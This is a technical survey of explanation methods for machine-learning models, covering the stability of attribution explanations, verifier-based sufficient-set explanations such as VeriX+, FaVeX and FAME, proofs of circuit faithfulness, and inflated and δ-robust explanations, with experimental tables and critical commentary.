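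Ghorbani and colleagues attribute their results to the network rather than to the explanation methods. A gradient map is supposed to show how sensitive the network is at one exact input, and they say the method is "doing what it is supposed to do" both before and after the change. The maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs between the two inputs. On this view, a faithful explanation of an unstable model should also be unstable, and a method that hides the instability leaves out something true about the model.

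This objection is partly right, as the score made from p and q shows. At (0.51, 0.50), a very small change in q has no effect, so (1, 0) is the correct gradient. A smoother method might give both features 0.5 at both points, which would be stable but wrong about the effect of small changes at either point.

Even so, the correct gradient could mislead a user. If p fell to 0.1, the score would fall only from 0.51 to 0.50, because q would then determine the score, but someone who reads that only p matters might expect it to collapse. An explanation that mentions both features is a better guide to the score over the whole neighbourhood. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* why stability is desirable in general. People often assume that an explanation of one input also applies to others that look similar, and may act wrongly if it does not. Ghorbani and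 colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an importance map to decide where to take a biopsy.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation should stay the same when the input changes slightly depends on what the explanation is for. They imagine an image classifier that uses both the object and background noise, though the noise matters only for some inputs. A developer who is debugging the classifier needs to see the noisy pixels. Someone who wants to understand both the classifier and the objects needs the features that matter consistently for similar inputs, and they argue that this person's explanation may have to be even more stable than the model. Hancox-Li (2020) similarly argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that stability is desirable to the extent that we are looking for real patterns in the world.

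*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones. Experiments give this only limited support. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness by removing groups of pixels and checking whether the output fell in proportion to the scores the explanation gave those pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the second most stable method and the least faithful. Integrated gradients was among the less stable methods but scored higher on faithfulness.

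*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports a milder conflict. Its smoothing procedure slightly lowered the usual faithfulness scores of some methods, but significantly raised scores designed to reward features that still matter under noise. The paper suggests that unsmoothed explanations score well partly by picking up fragile features. If so, the usual scores measure faithfulness to the model's behaviour at one point, while the noise-based scores measure faithfulness to its behaviour nearby.

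The dispute is narrower for sufficient sets, because a solver can check separately whether each set implies the prediction. If a user sees {a, c} for one applicant and {a, b} for a very similar one, both explanations are correct, but it would be a mistake to apply {a, c} to the second applicant. Explanations that tolerate changed values are meant to prevent this mistake.

### Telling an unstable model from an unstable explainer

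The easiest control is to explain the same input twice. Any difference between the two explanations must come from the method, since neither the input nor the model has changed. LIME gives different explanations even when the input stays the same.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP to two classifiers of the same kind of two-dimensional data. The explanations were fairly stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a neural network. Much of that variation therefore depended on the model. Dombrowski and colleagues compared five methods on the same model and showed that the variation also depends on the method.

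Some newer measures try to separate, in a single number, instability in the explanation from the model's own sensitivity to the input. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input, in the network's internal representation or in its output. The last two comparisons allow for a model that itself reacts strongly to a small change in the input.

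Kiourti and colleagues compare explanations only for inputs to which the network gives the same class and a similar score. Keeping the change small does not ensure this. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class about half the time, and noise of at most 0.06 changed it 85% of the time. They therefore trained a separate image generator for each input, which produced variants that met both conditions.

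Kiourti and colleagues tested the measure on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, each with a well-trained network and one whose training they had stopped early. On the photographs, the two networks' accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An older measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two networks. On the photographs, for instance, it put integrated gradients last for the well-trained network but fourth for the other. The new measure gave the same ranking for both networks on every dataset, which they take as evidence that it reflects the explanation method rather than the quality of the model.

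A constant ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure averages the raw distance between lists of scores, so a method whose scores are small overall will look stable for any network. A model can also reach similar outputs in different ways. The score made from p and q is identical at (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), so a measure based only on outputs would count the whole change in the explanation against the gradient method, even though the gradient was right at both points.

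*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* measures typical behaviour instead of the worst case. Its reliability index is 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation under small random noise. On brain recordings, movement data, electricity demand and images, SHAP and gradient methods were often unstable, while statistical measures such as mutual information scored higher. But mutual information describes how a feature relates to the output across a whole dataset and does not explain individual predictions. Any explanation that is the same for every input has Δ = 0 and a perfect index of 1. The paper says that its index must accompany tests of faithfulness, not replace them.

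Elangovan and Ting doubt that stability is a property of a model. They changed the network and kept the input the same, so their evidence applies to small input changes only by analogy. For each of three networks trained to sort chest X-rays into five classes, they compared the importance maps from an early and a late stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table gives the overlap between the important regions at the two stages, as a share of their combined area, for two closely related mapping methods.

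| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. A developer could therefore make either network look better by choosing the method, so Elangovan and Ting want claims of stability to name the method or use several. ResNet50V2 was the least stable with both methods, so its poor result is harder to attribute to the choice of method.

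## Computing explanations of neural networks with verifiers

An image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so deletion requires 784 queries, each checking whether the prediction stays the same when one more pixel can vary. Each query covers infinitely many images. Verifiers can answer these queries, but researchers built them to prove that a network has no adversarial examples within a distance ε of an input, so most explanations computed this way are distance-restricted.

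### How a verifier answers one query

Suppose a small network has two features, u and v, and computes the score

> s = 0.5 − ReLU(u − v) − ReLU(v − u),

where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. It predicts class 1 when s is above 0, which happens when u and v differ by less than 0.5. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.5. To check whether {v} is sufficient within distance 0.3, a verifier has to find out whether s stays above 0 while v is 0.5 and u takes any value from 0.2 to 0.8.

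Most modern verifiers use a method called branch and bound, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe in roughly these steps:

1. Search for a counterexample by running the network on some of the allowed inputs and moving them towards a lower score. If one of them changes the class, the set is insufficient.
2. Calculate a value that the score cannot fall below anywhere in the region. If this bound is above 0, the set is sufficient.
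3. If the bound is 0 or less, choose a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and treat the two cases separately. In each case the ReLU is a simple linear function, which usually tightens the bound. Repeat the steps for both cases.

With more than two classes, the score is the predicted class's output minus the highest output of any other class.

The simplest way to get a bound is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. In the example, u − v lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.3, and s is at least 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1. This bound is too low to prove that {v} is sufficient, because it subtracts 0.3 for both ReLUs even though they are never positive at the same time. Splitting on the sign of u − v gives a tighter bound. If u is at least v, the second ReLU outputs 0 and s is at least 0.2. The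 other case is symmetrical, so {v} is sufficient.

This layer-by-layer calculation of bounds is called bound propagation. A positive bound is a proof, but a negative one may only mean that the calculation was too crude. Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. CROWN, a widely used method, passes linear functions of the input through the network instead of plain ranges. For t between −0.3 and 0.3, ReLU(t) is at most (t + 0.3)/2. The limits for the two ReLUs add up to 0.3 because u − v cancels out, so the score is at least 0.2 and no split is needed.

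Deletion next checks whether v can also vary. The search in step 1 finds (0.8, 0.2), where the score is −0.1, so v stays and the explanation is {v}.

Each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers need a time limit. De Palma and colleagues used 60 or 300 seconds per query. If the verifier reaches the limit without an answer, the explanation method keeps the feature, just as it would after a counterexample. The explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal. In the example, if a verifier using interval arithmetic ran out of time before splitting, the method would keep both u and v, although either is enough alone.

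### Choosing the order and testing in batches

Wu, Wu and Barrett published the explanation tool VeriX in 2023. It tests pixels one at a time, starting with those that seem to matter least. To rank them, it sets each pixel to 0 or reverses its brightness and measures the effect on the network's confidence. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that this ranking ignores ε, although the guarantee covers only changes of up to ε. The paper introduces VeriX+, which lets each pixel vary by ε on its own and calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's output. VeriX+ tests the pixels with the highest bounds first, which makes explanations shorter.

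VeriX+ also saves time by testing pixels in batches. A single query checks whether half of the pixels can vary together. If they can, VeriX+ allows them all to vary; if not, it divides the half again. Each query tests the whole batch jointly, so VeriX+ avoids the error of dropping several pixels because each could be dropped alone. The result is the same as testing one pixel at a time in the same order. To save more time, VeriX+ starts ruling out the other classes with the one that has the second-highest output, because a counterexample is most likely there and a single counterexample ends the query.

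Wu and colleagues tested both tools on images of digits, traffic signs (GTSRB) and objects (CIFAR-10). The digit images have 784 pixels each, and the others have 1,024. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and ε was 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the rest. The table gives the average explanation size in pixels and the average time per image.

| Images and network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: time | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: time |
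|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 187 | 92 s | 180 | 28 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 | 439 s | 101 | 42 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529 | 615 s | 334 | 150 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 s | 356 | 251 s |
| Objects, fully connected | 589 | 438 s | 466 | 239 s |
| Objects, convolutional | 665 | 1,617 s | 554 | 371 s |

The new order accounts for all of the reduction in size. Wu and colleagues also tried QuickXplain, a search that can return different sets from plain deletion. With the old order, QuickXplain removed 44 to 63 more pixels from the traffic-sign explanations, but with the new order it removed less than one more pixel on average and took longer.

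According to Boumazouza and colleagues, the fully connected networks for digits and traffic signs had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, or 20 ReLUs in total.

In 2023, Bassan and Katz aimed for approximately smallest explanations with a provable limit on the error. Boumazouza and colleagues report that this method reuses verification results but is significantly slower than VeriX+. Such a limit can come from the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations. If several contrastive explanations share no features, their number is a lower limit on the size of any sufficient set. For the three-input neuron over the whole space, the contrastive explanations {a} and {b, c} prove that every sufficient set has at least two features, so {a, b} is as small as possible.

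### Shrinking the network or the formula

The time needed to answer a query grows quickly with the number of neurons. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* therefore merges neurons that behave similarly in the region around the input. The merged network outputs a range for each class, wide enough to contain the original network's output. If the lowest possible output for the predicted class is above the highest for every other class, the original network must predict that class.

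The paper illustrates this with a network that has three features and predicts class 2 for the input (0, 1, 1). Free features can vary between 0 and 1.

| Features held | Network | Output for class 1 | Output for class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 |
| Second and third | three neurons merged into one | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 |
| Third only | three neurons merged into one | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 |
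| Third only | two of the three merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 |

When the second and third features are held fixed, the most heavily merged network is enough for a proof. When only the third is fixed, that network's output ranges overlap. The method then looks for a counterexample in the merged network and runs the original network on it. If the original also changes class, the feature that was freed stays in the explanation. If not, the overlap came from merging, so the method separates some neurons and tries again. In the example, after separating one neuron, the method proves that the third feature alone is sufficient.

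This reduced the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for CIFAR-10 and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. Given enough time, the explanations are the same as those found with the original network. Under a time limit they are shorter, because the method processes more pixels in that time. After 100 seconds, the average explanation of a digit had 204 pixels, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion.

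*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the formula instead. It also lets free features take any value in their full range, not just values within a set distance of the input. For each feature, the method first uses interval arithmetic to try to prove that the feature can vary without changing the prediction. If that fails, an exact solver checks the feature, using a formula simplified with the intervals. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so when the intervals establish whether the input is positive, the solver has only one case to consider. This removed between 32% and 68% of the two-way choices, depending on the network.

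For a network with six layers of 12 neurons, explaining 180 small images of digits took 376 seconds, down from 3,505. For 20 MNIST images and six layers of eight neurons, the total fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds. The exact solver took 0.13 seconds of that, and almost all the remaining time went on calculating bounds and rewriting constraints. With this extra work, the method was slower than the original on eight of the 14 networks, most of them small. The largest network had eight layers of 12 neurons, so whole-space explanations still require very small networks.

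### Reusing work between queries

Consecutive queries in a deletion run often differ by a single pixel, yet a verifier normally starts each one from scratch. De Palma and colleagues' tool, FaVeX, reuses results from one query in the next. It starts the new query from the cases into which the verifier split the last problem. It also keeps the input that came closest to changing the class, and first searches for a counterexample by changing only the newly freed pixel in that input. Like VeriX+, FaVeX tests pixels in batches, but once a pixel fails on its own, it tests the rest one at a time, because the pixels that are hardest to free come last in the order and larger batches would mostly fail.

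For a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, the average time per explanation fell from 477 seconds with batches alone to 30 seconds. For CIFAR-10, it fell from 198 to 14 seconds. Reusing the saved cases and narrowing the search for counterexamples each accounted for nearly half the gain.

De Palma and colleagues then tested two much larger networks: CNN-3, with about 25,000 ReLUs, and CNN-7, with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. On both, ordinary deletion ran for between 45 minutes and seven hours per image without finding a counterexample. It kept each pixel in those explanations because the verifier had failed to reach an answer, so nobody knows how many of the pixels are necessary.

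De Palma and colleagues propose a "verifier-optimal explanation" to get more information out of such runs. When a query times out, the method marks the pixel as undecided but lets it vary in all later queries. This enlarges the region, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The final explanation consists of the undecided pixels and those for which the verifier found a counterexample. It is still sufficient, because the verifier has proved that the remaining pixels can vary together without changing the prediction.

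| Network and images | Method | Pixels in explanation | Pixels with a counterexample | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | ordinary | 248 | 0 | 45 min |
| CNN-3, digits | verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| CNN-3, objects | ordinary | 461 | 0 | 2.5 h |
| CNN-3, objects | verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| CNN-7, digits | ordinary | 452 | 0 | 4.0 h |
| CNN-7, digits | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 1.2 h |
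| CNN-7, objects | ordinary | 731 | 0 | 7.1 h |
| CNN-7, objects | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 1.8 h |

The figures for CNN-3 are averages over ten images, and those for CNN-7 over only three.

A counterexample means less here than in ordinary deletion, because it may depend on changes to undecided pixels. In De Palma and colleagues' small example, a network trained on breast cancer data with nine features, an ordinary run found a counterexample for feature 6, timed out on features 7 and 9, and proved that all the others could vary, including feature 8. In the verifier-optimal run, feature 7 was free after its timeout, and the verifier then found a counterexample for feature 8, although the ordinary run had proved that an explanation can omit it.

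### Freeing many features at once

The methods described so far depend on a good ordering of the features. To find one, they have to estimate which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, uses linear bounds to free many features at once without fixing an order in advance.

For each rival class, the bounds give how much of the predicted class's lead can be lost before the proof fails. They also give the most that varying each feature can reduce that lead. Because the bounds are linear, these maximum reductions add up, as the possible drops in score did for the three-input neuron. Any set of features can vary together if, for every rival class, the sum of their maximum reductions is no more than the lead that can be lost.

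One of the paper's examples has two rival classes with budgets of 10 and 20, and three features:

| Feature | Cost against the first rival | Cost against the second rival | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME first frees feature 3, which uses the smallest share of any budget, and then feature 1. The totals are then 5 out of 10 and 11 out of 20. Freeing feature 2 as well would bring the first total to 12, over the budget of 10, so feature 2 stays in the explanation. This rule doesn't always free as many features as possible, but in a single round it came within nine pixels of the optimum on average and was roughly ten times as fast as computing the optimum.

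Linear bounds become very loose when every pixel can vary, so FAME calculates them for a smaller domain, in which at most m pixels change at once, and uses them to free at most m pixels. It then recalculates the bounds with the freed pixels allowed to vary and looks for more pixels to free. If a minimal explanation is required, VeriX+ can reduce the result to one.

On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations averaged 322 pixels and took 7 seconds, against 338 pixels and 185 seconds for VeriX+. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were larger, averaging 333 pixels against 313 for VeriX+, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. Comparisons between papers are even less certain. Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ on the same fully connected digit network and at the same distance as Wu and colleagues, but their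 explanations averaged 280 pixels, while Wu and colleagues' averaged 180. Different images or time limits might account for this.

They also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, which let some signals skip layers. VeriX+ timed out or ran out of memory on this network. One round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, but repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper gives an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, although its extra stage should only free more. The explanations contained about 550 or 780 pixels, depending on which figure is right.

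CNN-7, which has 230,000 ReLUs, is the largest network any of these methods has handled. Computing an explanation took more than an hour, even though its developers had trained the network to be easy to verify. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are small compared with those in many real applications.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof for inputs within ε does not cover larger changes, which may be the ones a reader has in mind. Wu and colleagues discuss an explanation for a handwritten 2 that includes many black pixels in the centre of the image. They suggest that turning these pixels white might change the prediction to 8. This is plausible, but the proof does not cover that change, because with ε at 0.05 a black pixel can only become a very dark grey.

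The choice of ε is hard to justify. The distances in these experiments range from 0.05 to 0.25 for digits alone. Boumazouza and colleagues kept the values used for VeriX+ so that the results would be comparable, which is reasonable for a benchmark but doesn't help a user choose a distance for an application. De Palma and colleagues explained CNN-7's digit predictions at 0.25, slightly beyond the 0.2 that the network was trained to withstand. Increasing ε can only make the requirement stricter, because a set that is insufficient at one distance is also insufficient at any larger one.

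Many of the explanations are also too large to read. CNN-7's explanations covered more than half of each digit image and about 70% of each photograph. De Palma and colleagues say one digit's explanation is too large to be meaningful, although the pixels with counterexamples formed a recognisable change to the digit.

The size of an explanation can still be useful to someone who doesn't look at its pixels. On one of Wu and colleagues' digit networks, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. They trained a simple classifier to detect wrong predictions from the explanation's size and the network's confidence. The classifier was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, on samples in which half the predictions were wrong. Size was also better than confidence for detecting unfamiliar kinds of images, such as traffic signs shown to a digit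 network. Soria and colleagues had also found that explanations made of prototypes were longer for wrong predictions.

Finally, the proof applies to a mathematical description of the network, while users rely on a program that rounds its calculations. For the three-input neuron, if only c is held fixed within distance 0.3 of (0.9, 0.8, 0.3), a can fall to 0.6 and b to 0.5, where the score 2a + b + c − 2 is exactly 0. This is class 0, so {c} is not sufficient. In standard double-precision arithmetic, however, 0.9 − 0.3 is slightly above 0.6. A program that subtracts the 2 at the end still gets 0, but one that subtracts it before adding b and c gets about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and predicts class 1. So {c} can be sufficient for one program but not for another that implements the same formula.

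Such tiny differences matter only when the score is very close to the boundary. Deletion makes this more likely, because it keeps freeing features until the next one would break the guarantee. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds, as Soria and colleagues did for distances between prototypes, but this makes explanations longer. Wider bounds do not help if the deployed network differs in other ways, for example if engineers have compressed its weights to lower precision or changed how it resizes images, because the guarantee then applies to a different function from the one in use.

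The verifier and the explanation program may also contain bugs, and a false claim that no counterexample exists is hard to detect. Agreement between methods is weak evidence of correctness. De Palma and colleagues' variants of FaVeX returned explanations of almost identical average size when they used the same order, as correct programs should, but they all used the same verifier and would have shared its errors. Checking the final explanation with a second, independent verifier is a stronger test. It takes one query to check that the set is sufficient and one more for each feature in the set to check that it is minimal.

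### Proving that a circuit is faithful

Explanations can also consist of parts of the network instead of the input. In mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs, a circuit is a subset of a network's components that is supposed to produce some behaviour by itself. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the activations of all other components, often at zero or at their average, and checking that the output hardly changes on sample inputs. A circuit that passes may still fail on inputs very close to the samples, just as sampling can miss counterexamples to an explanation.

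*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to prove that the outputs of a circuit and the full network never differ by more than a tolerance δ for any input in a region around the samples. The method joins the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input, and the verifier checks the difference between their outputs. To find a small circuit, the method starts from the whole network and removes components one by one for as long as the proof succeeds.

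For comparison, they ran the same search with a test on sample inputs instead of the proof. The table shows how many of the circuits found by sampling were faithful throughout the region. Components were neurons for the digit dataset and convolutional filters for the others, including TaxiNet, a set of runway images for guiding taxiing aircraft.

| Dataset | Sampling: components | Sampling: faithful in region | Proof: components | Proof: time |
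|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the circuits found with proofs were faithful throughout the region, and on average they had at most about three more components than those found by sampling. The main drawback of using proofs was the extra time, since sampling took less than half a second.

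Hadad and colleagues also tested whether circuits stay faithful when the components outside them can take any values that occur for inputs in the region, instead of being fixed at zero or at their average. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with fixed values stayed faithful, depending on the dataset and on which values were used. The circuits found with proofs again all stayed faithful and were about the same size, but took between 3 and 90 minutes to find.

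Minimality is harder to guarantee for circuits than for sufficient sets, because adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. In one of the paper's examples, the components' outputs are combined by exclusive or, so two identical outputs cancel each other. The first component alone gives the correct result. Adding the second makes it wrong, and adding the third, which is identical to the second, makes it correct again. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop with all three, because removing any one of them makes the result wrong.

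Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful if the circuit has to be faithful for every input in the region and every value the outside components can take. The proof also requires that the outside values come from a region at least as large as the input region, and that any values the components can take separately can also occur together. Under these conditions, removing components one at a time leads to a circuit with no unnecessary parts.

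## Explanations that hold for ranges of feature values

An ordinary abductive explanation fixes every named feature at its exact value in the input, so an explanation that guarantees the prediction for a blood pressure of 140.0 may not guarantee it for 140.1. With real-valued features, hardly any other input will match an explanation exactly.

Distance-restricted explanations do not solve this problem, because they limit the features outside the explanation and still fix those inside it. Inflated and δ-robust explanations instead give the named features some room:

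| Explanation | Named features | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abductive | exact values | any value |
| Distance-restricted | exact values | within ε of the input |
| Inflated | a separate range for each, as wide as possible | any value |
| δ-robust | within δ of the input | any value |

### Widening one feature at a time

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from an abductive explanation and widen it:

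1. Give each named feature a range that contains only its value in the input.
2. Take one feature and raise the top of its range by a small step. Ask a solver whether the class is still guaranteed, and go on until it is not. Then go back one step.
3. Lower the bottom of the range in the same way.
4. Move on to the next feature, keeping the ranges already found.

In their main example, a student's final mark is the higher of a weighted average (30% quiz, 60% exam, 10% homework) and the mark for an optional project. A final mark of at least 7 and below 9 earns a B. One student gets 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, which earns a B. An abductive explanation is that the quiz mark is 5 and the project mark is 8. Widening these values in steps of 0.2 gives a quiz mark between 0 and 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8. The ranges show that a worse quiz mark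 would have made no difference, while a much better one could have led to an A.

For a categorical feature, the method tries adding each category in turn. Another example classifier predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and the colour of the car. For a young adult with a red car, the widened explanation covers young adults and seniors with red, blue, green or black cars. The method can never widen a yes-or-no feature, because allowing both values would mean dropping the feature, and a minimal explanation contains no feature that can be dropped.

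Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests of 100 trees, trained on 38 datasets. It widened explanations on all but three, which are artificial datasets with only yes-or-no features. Trees compare each feature with a limited number of thresholds, so the solver can treat the interval between two neighbouring thresholds as a single category, without a step size. Each explanation took 7 seconds on average across the datasets. In the worst case, widening the explanation increased the time from 0.8 seconds to 144 seconds.

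Widened ranges can also hide low model confidence, because the explanation guarantees only the class. If the method widens a range until the class is about to change, the explanation must cover some inputs close to the decision boundary. For the three-input neuron, whose score is 2a + b + c − 2, the explanation {a, b} with exact values keeps the score at 0.6 or above. After widening, it also covers inputs with scores barely above 0.

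### When the first feature takes all the room

Suppose the method widens {a, b} for the neuron's input (0.9, 0.8, 0.3). Higher values only raise the score, so both ranges can extend up to 1. If the method lowers a first, a can fall almost to 0.6, but b then has to stay at 0.8 or above. If it lowers b first, b can fall almost to 0.2, but a has to stay at 0.9 or above. In both cases, even a tiny drop in the other feature takes the input outside the explanation.

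The step size also affects the number of solver queries and the range found. Finding the lower limit of *a* takes 30 queries with steps of 0.01 and only two with steps of 0.2, but with the larger steps the range stops at 0.7.

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) addresses both problems. Its Onestep method uses the solver to find directly the nearest value at which a counterexample appears, which is 0.6 for a, and sets the limit just inside it. Twostep first widens each feature's range by only a share of the available room, then widens all the ranges as far as they will go. If the share is half, the lower limit falls to 0.75 for a and 0.65 for b on the first pass. On the second pass, the limit for a falls almost to 0.675 and the limit for b stays at 0.65, so both features have some room.

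The experiments compared the methods on 12 datasets, using linear classifiers and small neural networks. The table gives the average number of dataset records that match an explanation of a neural network's prediction. In these runs, Twostep used a quarter of the room on its first pass.

| Dataset | Features | Records | Onestep | Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 4 | 748 | 149.6 | 157.8 |
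| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 150 | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 8 | 768 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 34 | 351 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The 72.6% gain in coverage that the paper highlights is for the glass dataset, where the average rose from 1.46 records to 2.52. But on all five datasets with 13 or more features, an explanation of a neural network's prediction covered at most 1.07 records on average, so it almost never applied to any input except the one it came from.

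This happens because coverage shrinks with each feature an explanation names. If an explanation names 13 features and allows each half of its possible range, it covers only one in 8,192 possible inputs. Rocha Filho and colleagues also measured coverage on artificial inputs close to the original. For ionosphere and a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, they allowed these inputs to differ from the original by only 0.001 per feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, because with larger changes both methods might have covered none of them.

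### Setting the width first

A δ-robust explanation reverses the order of work. The user chooses the width δ, and the method then looks for features that guarantee the class at that width. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous manuscript, adapts the deletion procedure:

1. Let every feature vary by up to δ, and ask a verifier whether the class is still guaranteed. If not, stop, because no δ-robust explanation exists.
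2. Start with S as the set of all features.
3. Take a feature from S and let it take any value, while the others in S vary by up to δ and those already dropped take any value. If the class is still guaranteed, drop the feature from S.
4. Go on until every feature has had its turn, and return S.

This needs only one more query than ordinary deletion, whereas widening can need hundreds. Each feature can also have its own δ, so a hospital could set δ for blood pressure to the known error of its equipment.

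For the neuron, the lowest possible score is 0.6 − 3δ if the explanation names a and b, and 0.1 − 3δ if it names a and c. If it names all three features, the lowest score is 0.9 − 4δ. The class is guaranteed as long as this stays above 0, which gives the following explanations:

| Width δ | δ-robust explanations |
|---|---|
| Below 1/30 | {a, b} and {a, c} |
| From 1/30 to below 0.2 | {a, b} |
| From 0.2 to below 0.225 | {a, b, c} |
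| 0.225 and above | none |

Ordinary deletion returned {a, c} when it tested b first. With δ = 0.1, the same order returns {a, b}, because freeing b could now lower the score to −0.2. Requiring the ranges to have some width therefore rules out {a, c}, the more fragile explanation.

Requiring wider ranges can also add a feature to the explanation. The manuscript claims that the features of a δ-robust explanation always form an ordinary abductive explanation, but the third row of the table is a counterexample. Fixing a and b at their exact values is enough to guarantee the prediction, so {a, b, c} is sufficient but not minimal.

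The last row follows from the check in step 1. A δ-robust explanation exists exactly when the classifier is locally robust at distance δ, which is also when the distance-restricted explanation is empty. So at any distance, a user can have a δ-robust explanation or a distance-restricted explanation that names some features, but not both.

### How wide the ranges can be in practice

The manuscript tests the method on 100 inputs from each of its five tabular datasets, again with small neural networks and with features scaled from 0 to 1. It compares each δ-robust explanation with an inflated explanation that uses the same features and whose ranges are widened in steps of 0.01.

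| Dataset | Largest δ at which at least half the inputs had an explanation | Speed relative to widening, at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0.02 | 9 times as fast |
| Glass | 0.03 | 4 times as fast |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.07 | 27 times as fast |
| Diabetes | 0.08 | 11 times as fast |
| Wine | at least 0.09 | 14 times as fast |

Across all the widths, the δ-robust explanations were 4 to 30 times as fast to compute as the inflated ones and covered up to 20–50% of their "area", depending on the dataset. This area is probably the total width of the ranges, not the volume of the region they enclose. In the manuscript's example from the glass data, the inflated explanation still fixes potassium at a single value, so its region has no volume, yet the manuscript reports that the δ-robust explanation covers 43% of its area. If area does mean total width, the figures are a poor guide to how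 many inputs each explanation covers, because small differences in width multiply when an explanation names several features.

The evidence supports the speed advantage well, but the ranges are narrow. At δ = 0.03, fewer than half of the leaf inputs had any δ-robust explanation. For the others, by the equivalence with local robustness, changes of at most 3% of each feature's range could alter the network's prediction. A better search would not help with these inputs. The user would have to accept narrower ranges for at least some features, or a developer would have to train a more robust network.

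Inflated explanations always exist, since they start from an ordinary explanation and may leave some features at their exact values. This makes them the natural choice when some features can change much more than others without changing the prediction. If income can change a lot but age can't change at all, a single δ for all features has to be close to zero, while widening can still find a useful range for income.

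### One explanation for a group

The manuscript also uses ranges to explain a group of similar inputs with the same predicted class. The method averages the group's members, checks that the average gets the same class, and computes a δ-robust explanation for the average. The width of each feature's range is δ times the feature's standard deviation in the group, so features that vary more get wider ranges.

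The guarantee covers inputs within these ranges, but the group's members usually lie outside them. The manuscript states that its group explanations "are not formally valid for each individual sample in the group". The largest width tested was 0.18 standard deviations. If a feature followed a normal distribution, only about 14% of members would be that close to its average, and fewer would be that close on several features at once. The manuscript suggests splitting groups into smaller ones or limiting how far the unnamed features can move.

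The evidence for group explanations is therefore about feature importance. The manuscript again ranks features by how often they appear in explanations. The table gives the average correlation between a group's ranking and its members' rankings, and the third column gives the best result over all the widths tested.

| Dataset | Group, exact values (δ = 0) | Group, best δ | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
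| Glass | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Diabetes | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
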